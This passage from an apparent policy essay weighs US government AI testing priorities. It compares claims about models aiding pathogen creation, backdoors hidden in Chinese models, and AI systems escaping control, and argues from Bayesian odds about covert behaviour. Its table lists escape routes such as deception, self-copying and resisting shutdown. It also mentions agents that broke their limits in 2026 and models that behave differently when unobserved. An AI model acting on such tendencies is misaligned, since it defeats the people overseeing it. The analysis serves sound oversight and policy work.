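The dilemma is also worse for some dangers than for others. Criminals attack computers every day, so a government can learn from small attacks before a large one comes. An engineered pandemic or an AI system that escaped control might give no such warning, although the incidents of 2026 show that agents can break their limits in smaller ways first. Waiting for a demonstration is therefore tolerable for hacking but dangerous for biological weapons or loss of control. Lutnick, however, put hacking and biological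 weapons under the same phrase.

Bengio's experts mentioned two ways to ease the dilemma. Governments or companies can decide in advance which test results will trigger which precautions, or developers can be required to show that a model is safe before they release it. The first works only if somebody sets a threshold, and the second is subject to the limits that Seth and Sankarapu describe.

### Three claims compared

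Claims about a pathogen, a backdoor or an escape from control can all be judged by the five things a full justification must show.

| What the case needs | A model helps a novice make a pathogen | A Chinese model hides a backdoor | An AI system escapes control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A possible route | Advice on laboratory steps where novices fail | Planted behaviour that appears only after a trigger | Deception, self-copying or resistance to being switched off |
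| The capability | Models beat experts on written questions; novices in the trial probably gained a little | The developer needs the skill, and probably has it | Models have some of the separate skills; no test has shown the whole sequence |
| Someone or something to cause it | Few groups have both the wish and the other means | A rival state with power over the developer, but no public evidence that it has planted one | A tendency nobody can rule out; American agents broke their limits in 2026 |
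| Severe harm | Possibly thousands of deaths | Depends on what the model can reach | Extinction, according to some experts; others find the whole danger implausible |
| Testing that reduces it | Can lead to better safeguards, but not on open-weight copies | May find a backdoor but cannot prove there is none | Measures skills but cannot exclude a hidden objective |

The claim about pathogens has the best evidence on capability and is the only one that researchers have tested in a randomised trial. Its weakest part is the evidence that anyone would carry out such an attack. The claim about backdoors is strongest on motive, because a rival state plausibly has one and Chinese law already requires companies to censor their models. It depends on the developer's ability to plant a backdoor, which DeepSeek's scores in mathematics or hacking don't measure. The claim about escape rests mostly on how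 severe the harm could be and on partial evidence that models have the skills involved.

None of the claims has good evidence for all five parts, so a government has to assume some of them if it is going to test for anything. In 2025 American officials were willing to assume that somebody would want to make a biological weapon and that Beijing might plant a backdoor. They were less willing to assume that an American model might acquire a dangerous tendency by accident.

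### Covert behaviour in foreign and American models

If all of CAISI's work had been limited to "demonstrable" risks, self-replication would have had a stronger case for inclusion in June 2025 than backdoors. UK AISI had already published RepliBench, while the U.S. Department of Commerce could describe backdoors only as a "possibility". Lutnick named covert behaviour only in adversaries' systems, and so applied a lower standard of proof to suspicions about a rival's model than to suspicions about a domestic one.

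The best defence of this difference is that a known adversary supplies a motive, and a motive changes the odds. Suppose, purely for illustration, that officials put the chance of a planted backdoor at 5% for a Chinese model and 0.1% for an American one. Then testers find something odd in both, such as worse code whenever a prompt mentions certain subjects. Suppose such a pattern is ten times as likely in a model with a backdoor as in one without. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by ten in each case:

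- for the Chinese model, odds of 5 to 95 become 50 to 95, a probability of about 34%;
- for the American model, odds of 1 to 999 become 10 to 999, a probability of about 1%.

The same finding would justify an investigation of the first model and perhaps only a note on the second. Officials can treat the two differently without being inconsistent, provided they have grounds for their starting estimates. The motive also explains why a clean result reassures them little. If a search would find only one backdoor in five, a clean result lowers the 5% estimate only to about 4%.

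This defence justifies looking harder at Chinese models, but it does not justify leaving covert behaviour in American ones unmentioned. If the reason for concern is a hostile state's motive, the concern covers any model that state could tamper with, including American ones. Khlaaf and Myers West warn that weaknesses in the AI supply chain may let outsiders change a commercial model's training data or parameters.

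The risk also depends on how much the models are used. If federal agencies used American models 50 times as much as Chinese ones, a 0.1% probability of harm from American models would matter as much as a 5% probability from Chinese ones. And an adversary's motive is no evidence about dangers that don't involve an adversary, such as the break-ins by American companies' own agents in 2026.

Lutnick may have had a practical reason for his wording. CAISI tests American models with their developers' consent, and a company might be slower to hand over a model to an institute whose stated task is to look for malice in it. CAISI could avoid that problem by testing every model, wherever it comes from, for whether it behaves differently when it has no sign that anyone is testing it.
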